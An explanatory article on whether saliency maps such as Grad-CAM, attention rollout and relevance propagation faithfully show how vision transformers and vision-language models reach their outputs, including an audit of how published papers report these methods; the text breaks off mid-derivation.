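# Whether saliency maps show what vision models understand or how they reason

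## What a saliency map is and what it is taken to show

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to a computer vision model's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. An attribution method is any procedure that produces such a map from a model, an image and a chosen output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described an early one for image-recognition networks. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a widely used successor, and researchers now apply it well beyond the networks it was designed for. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, read 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers, a newer type of network, and found that 135 used the heatmap only as an illustration. For the methods they examined closely, researchers had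 often taken the heatmap as evidence that the model focuses on the regions that matter for the task.

The paper that introduced the method, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, contains a photograph of a dog and a cat. VGG-16, an image classifier, gives the label "boxer" a probability of 0.40. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" glows on the dog and leaves the cat dark, and the map for "tiger cat" does the reverse. It is easy to come away thinking that the network knows what a dog is. That conclusion packs together four claims:

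1. The highlighted region affected the output.
2. Within that region, the network used the features a person would use.
3. The network understands what a dog is.
4. The person looking at the map now understands the network.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. The claim that the region affected the output is about cause and effect in one network and one image, and anyone with access to the network can test it by altering the region. But the region contains many features, such as the dog's muzzle, coat colour, fur texture and perhaps a collar, and a map that highlights the whole animal does not show which of them affected the output. A claim about what the network understands also covers photographs it has never processed. The last claim is about a person, and the natural way to test it is to see whether she can predict what the network will do with the next picture.

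Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a map can highlight the region a network relies on without showing the reason for its prediction. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, where a person would also look. The network had learned to use gender as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is about. In the training data, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps helped by directing the researchers to the face, but they needed the pattern of errors and the count of training pictures to work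 out that the network was using gender.

### Class scores, gradients and the grid inside a CNN

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities: P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), where the sum is over all classes k. Attribution methods usually start from the score, because a probability can rise without any new evidence for its class. Suppose a network with two classes gives an image a score of 5 for dog and 3 for cat, which makes the probability of "dog" 88%. If we smudge the part of the image that supported "cat" until the cat score falls to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%, although the dog score hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores for this reason when they generated images to represent a class, and Grad-CAM also starts from the score.

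The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. In a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, the slopes are the weights w and are the same for every image I. A deep network is far from linear overall, but it is approximately linear very close to a given image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took the slopes at that image as the importance of its pixels. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, gives all the slopes in a single backward pass. For each pixel, their map keeps the largest slope among the red, green and blue values, ignoring sign. A very small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot.

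Because the map drops the sign of the slope, a pixel whose brightening would lower the dog score appears as bright as one whose brightening would raise it by the same amount. The slope also describes only small changes. The score can be nearly flat around an image the network already classifies with confidence, even though painting over the dog would lower it sharply. Occlusion measures that larger change directly by covering one patch at a time and recording the drop in the score, but it requires a new run of the network for every patch.

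Grad-CAM computes gradients inside the network instead of at the pixels. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the older type of image network to which VGG-16 belongs, the last convolutional layer is a convenient place to do this. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the maps shrink along the way, to 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Each cell draws on a wide patch of the photograph, but the top left cell still corresponds to the top left of the picture. Grad-CAM weights these maps by averaged gradients and adds them up, so its result already has the layout of the image and only needs stretching to full size.

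### How a vision transformer reaches its answer

A vision transformer (ViT) represents an image as a list of tokens instead of such grids. In the standard design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network first cuts the image into square patches. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 patches along each side and 196 in all. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear step turns into a patch token, the list of numbers that represents the patch from then on. The network then puts a CLS token (for "classification") in front of the patch tokens. It belongs to no patch, and its starting values, learned in training, are the same for every image. Finally, the network adds a learned position code to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else records where a patch came from.

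The base-sized model then applies twelve layers, each of which begins with attention. For each token, attention computes weights over all 197 tokens, including the token itself. The weights sum to one, and attention uses them to compute a weighted average of information from the tokens. Each layer runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing state. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the final state of the CLS token to compute class scores.

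The dog can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries content from its patches into the CLS token at some layer, either directly or through other patch tokens. The fourteen-by-fourteen grid of patches resembles VGG-16's last grid only in size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a CNN has two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, whereas their model uses them almost only at the start, when it cuts up the image. By the middle layers, a token that began as the dog's left ear may carry a good deal of content from the sofa behind the dog.

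One can still arrange the 196 patch tokens in a square and colour them in, but as Wall and colleagues note, this makes a picture whether or not the network keeps a spatial layout internally. They ran a ViT on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which it labelled correctly, and computed maps from different layers and internal quantities. Some heatmaps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like negatives of the first kind. A reader who sees only one of these maps in a published figure cannot tell what the others looked like.

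### Faithfulness and plausibility

Which of those maps to trust depends on what one wants from them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about NLP models, but the same distinction applies to vision models.

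An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes out reasons for the model's decisions and is trained on reasons people wrote. Its reasons will sound convincing, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this tool than without it, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to an error. But every map would be a false account of how the model works, so a tool can be useful without being faithful.

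An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still fail to make sense to people. As an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues mention that a complete description of the model is arguably the only fully faithful explanation, but for a deep network nobody could read it. In a more ordinary case, a classifier might recognise boats by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water, and many viewers would conclude that the map was broken.

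Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject correct labels as a standard, since an explanation method should work equally well on the model's mistakes. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, they consider a strict yes or no unproductive and instead want to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

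### A test for understanding

"Understanding" also needs a narrower definition before anyone can test it. A workable one is that a model understands something, for the purposes of a task, to the extent that its answer changes when the relevant content of the image changes and stays the same when only irrelevant content does. If a model labels a photo of a dog on a lawn "boxer", it should drop that label when a cat replaces the dog but keep it when a carpet replaces the lawn. This definition leaves out much of what people mean by the word, such as knowing that dogs bark or that a boxer is a breed. But it allows for degrees of understanding, applies to any classifier, and can be tested without first settling what happens inside the model.

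VGG-16 fails it on the very photograph that opened the discussion. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the pixels by amounts too small to see, choosing the changes so as to fool the network, which then labelled the picture "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. "Boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰. They computed the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" once more, and it still lay on the dog. They count this as a strength, since the method goes on locating the animal under attack, and as a point about locating things that is fair. As evidence of understanding it is awkward, because a map in the right place accompanied both a reasonable answer and an absurd one. (The map for "airliner", the class the network now preferred, would be a different map.)

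Researchers have a similar-looking test for the maps themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and one way to check that claim is erasure, which means deleting the highest-scoring parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Erasure uses the map to determine which parts are relevant, whereas the test for understanding uses the task. A network that recognises boats by water could therefore have a map that passes the erasure test perfectly and still fail the test for understanding when shown a photo of a boat on a trailer.

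### Human saliency and the three views

In the study of human vision, a "saliency map" shows which parts of a scene draw people's eyes. Researchers record these maps with eye-trackers, and "gaze map" is a clearer name for them. "Attention" is even more ambiguous than "saliency", because it can refer to a person's gaze, to the mixing step inside a transformer, or loosely to any heatmap made from a model. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model maps directly and treats eye-tracking data as "ground truth" for the models' maps, but says that a model is not better merely because it resembles people.

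Their chest X-ray results support that caution. They trained one ViT in full and another with its pretrained layers frozen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen model's maps scored 0.65 for similarity to human gaze, and the fully trained model's maps scored 0.48. But the frozen model classified 73.8% of the images correctly, compared with 81.3% for the fully trained model. One dataset cannot establish how similarity to gaze relates to accuracy in general, but it shows that a model whose maps look more human can be less accurate.

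There are three competing views of what a saliency map shows. One is that a map is evidence that the model reasons soundly if it highlights the places where people look or that an expert would mark. Another is that a map should be trusted only if it passes tests on the model itself, however sensible it looks. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defends the most sceptical view, that even an accurate map does not explain a decision because it does not show what the network does with the region it marks.

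## How Grad-CAM is computed for a vision transformer

Grad-CAM turns the contents of one layer of a network into a heatmap in four steps. In a CNN, the kind of network it was made for, the calculation starts from the layer's feature maps. Write A_k(i) for the value of feature map k at grid cell i, Z for the number of cells, and S for the score of the class under examination. Selvaraju and colleagues run the image through the network and then backpropagate from S to the layer, which yields a slope ∂S/∂A_k(i) for every feature map at every cell. They average the slopes over each map to get a single weight for it:

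w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂S/∂A_k(i)

Next they add the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and set any negative total to zero:

M(i) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i))

Finally they enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM drops the negative totals to keep only the features that raise the score, since cells with negative totals probably belong to some other class in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately. But dropping the negative totals makes a cell that counted against "boxer" look the same as a cell that had no effect on the score.

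### What the formula assumes about feature maps

The formula makes sense only if every feature map has the same layout as the image, so that cell i always refers to the same place. It also gives each map one weight for the whole image, which assumes that a feature has the same meaning and the same effect on the score wherever it appears.

For one family of CNNs the second assumption holds exactly. These networks average each of their last feature maps into a single number and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier with weights v_k. Apart from a constant, the score is then

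S = Σ_k v_k (1/Z) Σ_i A_k(i) = Σ_i Σ_k (v_k/Z) A_k(i)

The slope is v_k/Z at every cell, so averaging the slopes loses no information. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the cell totals add up to the class score, so the map is an exact breakdown of that score by position. An older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), works only on networks of this kind. Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM to networks with further processing after the last convolutional layer.

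VGG-16 is such a network, and its later layers can treat a feature differently depending on where it occurs. If a small increase in a feature raises the score when it occurs in the top half of the picture and lowers the score equally when it occurs in the bottom half, the average slope is zero, and the feature disappears from the map although the network uses it. The weights are therefore an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a partial linearisation of the rest of the network.

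Applying Grad-CAM to a CNN also requires choosing a layer, but the default is the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected that layer to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. When they tried earlier layers of one CNN, ResNet, the maps were much worse at telling one class from another.

### Six candidate tensors in every layer

A ViT has no feature maps, so the user must choose which of its internal tensors (arrays of numbers) to use instead. Wall and colleagues identify six candidates in every layer. The table below lists them in the order the network computes them, with their sizes in ViT-B/16, the base-sized model with 16-pixel patches. Each has 197 rows, one per token. "MLP" (multilayer perceptron) is the small network that follows attention.

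| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | Slope of the class score at the patch tokens, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering attention | 197 × 768 | Not zero |
| Attention matrix, one per head | 197 × 197 | Not zero in the CLS token's row, zero in the patches' rows |
| Head output, one per head | 197 × 64 | Zero |
| Normalised tokens entering the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | Zero |
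| Layer output (the residual stream, or running state of each token) | 197 × 768 | Zero |

If a tensor holds 768 features per token, each feature can serve as a feature map. For example, the values of feature 300 at the 196 patches form a 14-by-14 map, and Grad-CAM weights and adds all 768 such maps. The entries of an attention matrix instead measure how much each token draws on each other token. In this case, the maps usually come from the CLS token's row, which has one entry per patch, and each of the twelve heads supplies one map.

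The name Grad-CAM is used both for maps made from token features, which mark patches whose contents correspond to a higher score, and for maps made from the attention matrix, which mark patches that the CLS token takes information from. Wall and colleagues also expect the tensors computed after attention to match the image less closely, since attention has mixed the patches. But this is a difference of degree, because the tokens entering attention in the twelfth layer have already been mixed eleven times.

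The user must also choose among the twelve layers. In Wall and colleagues' maps of the terrier, intermediate layers often produced more plausible pictures than the last one. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) compared a new attribution method with Grad-CAM, and found by trial that Grad-CAM gave its best results at layer 8 of ViT-B/16.

The documentation for pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used library, suggests different layers for a ViT. Its *Introduction* recommends the normalised tokens that enter attention in the last layer, and says that a user who is unsure can average the maps from several layers. The ViT example in its tutorial, *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, uses the output of the second-to-last layer instead. The last layer begins by normalising this output, which rescales every token, so the two choices may produce different maps.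 The tutorial's general advice is to use the latest layer before the classifier. On a standard ViT, that would be the output of the last layer, where averaging over the patches fails.

### Why the patch slopes vanish in the last layer

Let x_i be the state of token i as it enters the last layer, r_i its state after attention, and z_i its state after the MLP. The layer computes

r_i = x_i + Σ_h W_h Σ_j a_h(i, j) v_h(j)

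z_i = r_i + MLP(r_i)

Here a_h(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j when it updates token i, v_h(j) is the content it takes from token j, and W_h is a learned matrix. (The formulas omit normalisation, which acts on each token separately and does not affect the argument.)

The classifier computes S from z_CLS alone, so the slope of S with respect to a patch token's final state z_i is exactly zero. The MLP processes each token separately, so z_CLS depends on r_CLS but not on any other token's state after attention. The slopes of S with respect to the patches' r_i are therefore zero too. The slope with respect to a head's output for a patch token is also zero, because the network adds that output only to that patch's state.

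So in the last layer, the patches can affect the score only through the sum that updates the CLS token, Σ_j a_h(CLS, j) v_h(j). The network computes both a_h and v_h from the tokens entering attention, so the slopes at that point aren't forced to zero. Earlier layers don't have the zero-slope problem, because a patch's output can still reach the CLS token through attention in a later layer.

Averaging the patch slopes over the last layer's output gives 768 weights of zero and a blank map. The map would be blank for any photograph and any class, because only the CLS token goes into the classifier, so it carries no information about the dog. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) had this problem when comparing their own method with Grad-CAM in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They used the CLS token's attention in the last layer instead, which they justified as "the best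 way we found". Cheng (2025) points out that the other tokens in the last layer also go untrained, since they don't go into the classifier.

Some ViTs have no CLS token and average the final patch tokens instead. Each of these tokens then contributes directly to the classifier's input, so Grad-CAM, which is exact for some CNNs, is close to exact when applied to them.

### Weights from the patches or from the CLS token

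Wall and colleagues describe two ways to get the weights. One follows the CNN formula and averages the gradients over the 196 patch tokens, leaving out the CLS token. The other uses only the gradients at the CLS token to weight the patch features.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image has four patches in a two-by-two grid, with two features per token. The slopes of the class score at the four patches are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first feature, and −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for the second. Averaging over the patches gives the weights (0.5, −0.25). The slopes at the CLS token are (−0.2, 0.6).

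| Patch | Features | Map with patch-averaged weights | Map with CLS weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, top left | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2, top right | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 3, bottom left | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4, bottom right | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

For patch 3, the patch-averaged weights give 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which becomes zero, and the CLS weights give −0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Switching from the patch-averaged weights to the CLS weights moves the peak from the top left of the image to the bottom left. If the dog were in the top left and the carpet in the bottom left, one map would highlight the dog and the other the carpet, even though both maps use the same network, image, layer and class score.

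The arithmetic in both columns is correct. The slope at a patch measures how the score would change if that patch's feature rose slightly and the change then reached the CLS token, while the slope at the CLS token measures the effect of raising the CLS token's own feature. Applying CLS slopes to the patches assumes that feature 300 means the same thing in a patch token as in the CLS token, which the formula does not guarantee.

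At the output of the last layer, patch-averaged weights correctly produce a blank map, because the final patch tokens have no effect on the answer. CLS weights usually still produce a picture, which colours each patch by how closely its final features resemble those that would raise the score if they were in the CLS token. This may well pick out the dog, even though the coloured tokens had no influence on the output.

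Bousselham and colleagues used a third recipe, which averages over all the tokens, including CLS. In the output of the last layer, every term of that average except the CLS token's is zero, so the recipe gives a fainter version of the CLS-weighted map there. At the layer they chose, including the CLS token in the average raised the score on a test of locating objects from 8.18 to 8.72 out of 100. It also did slightly better when they erased parts of the image. They considered both options valid and consistent with the original design of Grad-CAM, and they kept the CLS token because the results were better with it.

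### Combining heads and returning to a grid

If the chosen tensor has a separate version for each of the twelve heads, the user has to merge them. The user can add the heads' contributions at each patch and then set negative totals to zero, or set negative contributions to zero within each head and then add. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −3 at one patch, and 1 and 1 at another. Adding first gives the patches 0 and 2. Removing the negatives first gives them 3 and 2, which makes the first patch brighter even though its contributions have opposite signs.

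The user then drops the CLS token and arranges the remaining 196 values row by row in a 14-by-14 square, the same order in which the network cut up the picture. The software enlarges the square, either smoothly or in visible blocks, and rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1.

The rescaling makes the heatmap easy to see but removes all information about strength. A map with values from 0 to 0.001 looks as vivid as one with values from 0 to 10, so two equally bright heatmaps may come from a layer where the patches matter a great deal and one where they hardly matter.

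### Vision-language models and access to internals

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text as well as an image. Some VLMs combine the two through cross-attention, in which each text token draws on the image's patch tokens. The attention matrix then has a row for every word (or piece of a word) and a column for every patch, so each word can have its own map. To make a word's map, the user picks a score to differentiate, such as the model's score for how well the caption matches the image. The user then averages the score's slopes along the word's row to get one weight per head, and uses those weights to sum the heads' rows. The tensors computed later in the cross-attention step have one row per word and none per patch, so they cannot be turned into a map of the image.

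Wall and colleagues tried this on BLIP, a VLM that can score how well a caption fits a photograph, with the caption "A dog on a white bed." The maps varied by word and layer. In the late layers, the maps for ordinary words faded because the model computes its matching score from a special text token, and the gradients at the other words approach zero. Many published versions average the maps over all the words. The maps for ALBEF, an earlier VLM, were averaged this way, using cross-attention from the third layer of the part that combines image and text. Such a map reflects the match between a text and an image, so a different caption can produce a different map of the same photograph.

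Some VLMs, such as CLIP, have no cross-attention. CLIP processes the image and the text in separate networks and compares the results, so researchers generally compute its Grad-CAM maps from patch tokens inside the image network. They face the same choices as with an ordinary ViT, and must also choose which score to differentiate. One adaptation uses the probability of a caption instead of its raw score, so the map also depends on the competing captions.

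All these versions require the model's weights, and usually some study of its code, because the user has to read out a tensor in the middle of the computation and send gradients back to it. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial tells users to print the model and, if they are still unsure, to read its source code. Its author also reports that choosing the whole encoder of one ViT as the target yields no gradients, and that he had not worked out why. Outsiders cannot compute a Grad-CAM map for a VLM offered only as an online service, because the company gives its customers neither the tensors nor the gradients.

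Occlusion and other methods that alter the image do not have this restriction. Chefer and colleagues note that these methods work without access to the model's internals but require a lot of computation. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### What published papers report

Wall and colleagues studied which of these choices researchers make and whether they report them. On 17 April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened the remaining 550 or so papers by hand and added earlier work that some of the papers relied on, which gave them their 175 papers. They counted a model as a ViT if it represents images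 at least partly as tokens. This includes VLMs, which account for 54 of the papers.

They sorted the papers by what each gave as the basis for its maps:

| Basis for the maps | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies its use on a ViT, or explicitly follows earlier work that applied it to one | 26 | 15% |
| Cites such earlier work without stating that it used the same method | 18 | 10% |
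| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| Cites nothing | 13 | 7% |

A reader who follows the citation in one of the 101 papers will find a formula for a grid of feature maps, which a standard ViT does not have. The citing paper's code may well be sound, but readers cannot tell from the citation which tensor, layer or weights produced the heatmap.

The 26 better-documented papers also use different methods. Thirteen present their own adaptation, and the other thirteen borrow one of these, with eight following ALBEF and three following Chefer and colleagues. One adaptation, for choosing the important parts of a video, stays close to the CNN formula and weights the MLP's output features. Another, which guides attacks on image classifiers, multiplies gradients and features directly without averaging the gradients.

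A third adaptation, from a 2025 paper by Xue and colleagues on classifying lung nodules, averages the slopes over the features of each token, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per feature. The formula, as Wall and colleagues reproduce it, then sums the weighted tokens over all patches. Read literally, this gives one number per feature, with no values for individual patches to lay over the scan. Some further step must have produced the published heatmaps, but Wall and colleagues could not find a detailed account of it.

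Most of the papers (135, or 77%) used the heatmap only as a picture, while 17 (10%) used it in a quantitative analysis and 23 (13%) made it part of a larger system, for instance to propose an object's outline that the system then refined. In those systems, an undocumented choice of tensor can change the output as well as the illustration.

The audit covers only three sources, and its categories required judgement because many papers described their methods vaguely. It examined how papers reported their methods and did not test whether any of the maps was faithful. Even a carefully documented map can misrepresent the model. Still, the audit found that "we applied Grad-CAM" does not specify which procedure was used when the model is a ViT.

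### The freedom to choose among maps

Choosing among six tensors, two sets of weights and twelve layers gives 144 possible maps for a single image and class. Wall and colleagues also count the CLS token's unweighted attention in each layer, which adds twelve, and conclude that one ViT-B/16 has well over 100 plausible maps. Different ways of combining the heads would increase the number further.

Authors can therefore pick a convincing picture from a large supply, perhaps without meaning to. A researcher who gets a blotchy map from one layer and keeps trying others until the dog lights up may believe she has fixed a bug. But if she stops when a map looks sensible, its appearance is no longer evidence about the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the maps were independent and that each had a 5% chance of highlighting the dog for reasons unrelated to how the network reached its answer.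 The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real maps from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so nobody knows the right figure, but the chance rises with every map she tries.

The audit does not establish how often this happens. Some authors surely use a library's default and publish the resulting map. Choosing among maps can also be legitimate. Bousselham and colleagues and Chefer and colleagues both picked the version of Grad-CAM that worked best for them, but they disclosed the choice, and it favored Grad-CAM, which they were comparing with their own methods.

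Even so, their tables show how the loose definition affects published results. Both teams tested attribution methods on a base-sized ViT trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They covered progressively more of each image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and averaged the network's accuracy across these steps. A lower figure means that the map was better at identifying pixels the network relied on. The teams' figures for two methods based on attention weights alone, about 20 and 24, match to within 0.02. But for Grad-CAM, Chefer and colleagues report 34.1 and Bousselham and colleagues report 26.9.

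The difference very probably comes from how Grad-CAM is defined in each paper. The network can hardly be the cause, since the other figures match so closely. Bousselham and colleagues also list a method called AttentionCAM, which applies gradient weights to the last layer's attention matrices, and its figures are within about half a point of those that Chefer and colleagues gave for Grad-CAM. The earlier paper's Grad-CAM thus seems to be the later paper's AttentionCAM, while the later paper's Grad-CAM seems to be a different procedure. In the earlier table, Grad-CAM does far worse than simply displaying the attention weights (34 against 24), but in the later table it does only a little worse (27 against 24).

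Wall and colleagues do not recommend any one version, but they ask authors to state which tensor and layer they used, which score they differentiated, where the weights came from, how they combined the heads and how they converted the result back to a grid. Another researcher could then reproduce the map, but would not know how many others the authors had looked at first, and it could still be the most flattering of 156. To prevent this, authors would have to choose the method before they see the pictures they plan to publish, or show the maps from every layer.

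Using the same layer for every model can also make comparisons misleading. Bousselham and colleagues compared ViTs of identical design trained on different collections of images and captions, and measured how strongly each layer contributed to the maps from their own method within the outline of the object. The last layer contributed most in two of the models, and the second-to-last in a third. The middle layers contributed more for the class "person" than for other classes. If a researcher compares two models at the same layer and one has tidier maps, the layer may simply have suited that model better.

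## Maps made from attention weights and from propagated relevance

A ViT's attention weights can serve as a saliency map without any gradients. In every layer, each head assigns the CLS token one weight per patch. To make the simplest map, the user averages the last layer's weights over the H heads and arranges the 196 results in a square:

M(j) = (1/H) Σ_h a_h(CLS, j)

As before, a_h(CLS, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j when updating the CLS token. The map relies on the assumptions that a patch token in the last layer still represents the patch it started from, and that a larger weight means a more important patch. Both are doubtful, and most of the methods below try to address one or both.

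### Attention rollout

Attention rollout deals with the mixing of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for text models as a way to trace content back to the input. They average each layer's attention matrices over the heads to get A_l. They then add the identity matrix I, which stands for the skip connection (the path that carries a token's existing state past the attention step), and halve the sum so that each row again adds up to one:

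Â_l = ½ (A_l + I)

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer back to the first gives R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1, and the CLS token's row of R is the map.

Suppose a network has two layers and two tokens, CLS and a patch that shows a dog. In the table, "CLS from dog" is the share of the CLS token's new state that comes from the dog token.

| | CLS from CLS | CLS from dog | Dog from CLS | Dog from dog |
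|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, with skip connection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, with skip connection | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The dog's content can reach the final CLS token in two ways. It can enter the CLS token in layer 1 and stay there (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or remain in the dog token during layer 1 and enter the CLS token in layer 2 (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Rollout adds the two and gives the dog 0.36. The last layer's attention weight alone would give it 0.2, because that weight excludes what the CLS token took in during layer 1.

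Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by how much blanking out each one changed the probability of the right answer, then compared that ranking with the rankings from raw attention and rollout. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared the rankings with gradients instead. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout was hardly better than raw attention and neither was much use.

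Attention rollout assumes that information moves between tokens in proportion to the attention weights, and that half of each token's state comes through the skip connection in every layer. A real network adds the attention output to the token's existing state, and either can be much larger than the other.

Multiplying many such matrices also tends to make their rows alike. In the example, the two rows differ by 0.6 after layer 1 and by 0.42 after layer 2. Repeating this pair of layers to make twelve would shrink the difference to 0.42⁶, or about 0.005. The CLS token's map would then be nearly identical to any other token's, and would mostly show which patches receive attention in general. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this narrowing in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and found that it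 grew with depth. Their models don't process images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a ViT. They use rollout only to describe how attention spreads content, and reject it as a faithful account of the whole model.

### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention adds Σ_h W_h Σ_j a_h(i, j) v_h(j) to the state of token i. The weight a_h(i, j) only scales the value vector v_h(j), the content taken from token j, so a large weight has little effect on the score if the score hardly depends on that vector.

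Suppose a head in the last layer gives a carpet patch a weight of 0.7 and a dog patch a weight of 0.2. If one unit of the carpet's content would raise the "boxer" score by 0.1 and one unit of the dog's content would raise it by 3, the carpet contributes 0.07 and the dog 0.6. An attention map would still show the carpet as more than three times as important as the dog. The dog's content might also lower the "tiger cat" score by 2 per unit, a contribution of −0.4. The dog patch's attention weight is 0.2 for both classes, because the network computes it without reference to any class. Raw attention and rollout therefore produce the same map for both classes, and they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

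Attention weights also don't reflect the MLPs, which transform every token between attention steps. A patch with a modest weight may supply the feature that a later MLP turns into a high score.

Attention weights can mislead people about which features a model relies on. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, cites experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put very little attention on certain features while still relying on them heavily. The resulting attention patterns deceived human evaluators.

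Rollout still has defenders. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favours it over gradient-based methods as a closer measure of how a transformer routes information, but accepts that it is not specific to a class. That is a fair description of what rollout measures, but routing only partly determines the model's answer.

### Relevance propagation and gradient-weighted attention

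Chefer and colleagues designed their 2020 method to cover the parts of the network that attention weights leave out. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which places one unit of relevance on the chosen class and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, the rule divides the relevance of each number in the network among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a number has relevance 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

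Skip connections make the propagation rule unstable. If the two branches contribute 101 and −100 to a sum of 1, the rule gives them 101 and −100 times the relevance of the sum. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance of the branches, which keeps the total fixed and each branch's share within bounds. They then multiply the relevance of every attention weight by the slope of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix. Finally, they multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

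The map changes with the chosen class because the relevance and the slopes both start from that class. The previous section described a test that covers the highest-scoring pixels first, where a lower score is better. On that test, the method scored 17.0, rollout scored 20.1, and raw attention scored 24.0. Most of the gain came from the new weighting, since the score was still 18.0 when Chefer and colleagues used only the last layer and skipped the multiplication through the network.

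A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped relevance propagation and used the attention weights themselves. For each layer they compute

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∂S/∂A × A)

where the multiplication is entry by entry. Starting from R = I, they update R ← R + Ā R from the first layer to the last and read off the CLS token's row. The user needs only the attention matrices and one backward pass, and the same idea extends to models that combine images with text.

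It is easiest to see why the slope helps in the last layer. If g is the slope of the class score with respect to the CLS token's state after attention, then

∂S/∂a_h(CLS, j) = g · W_h v_h(j)

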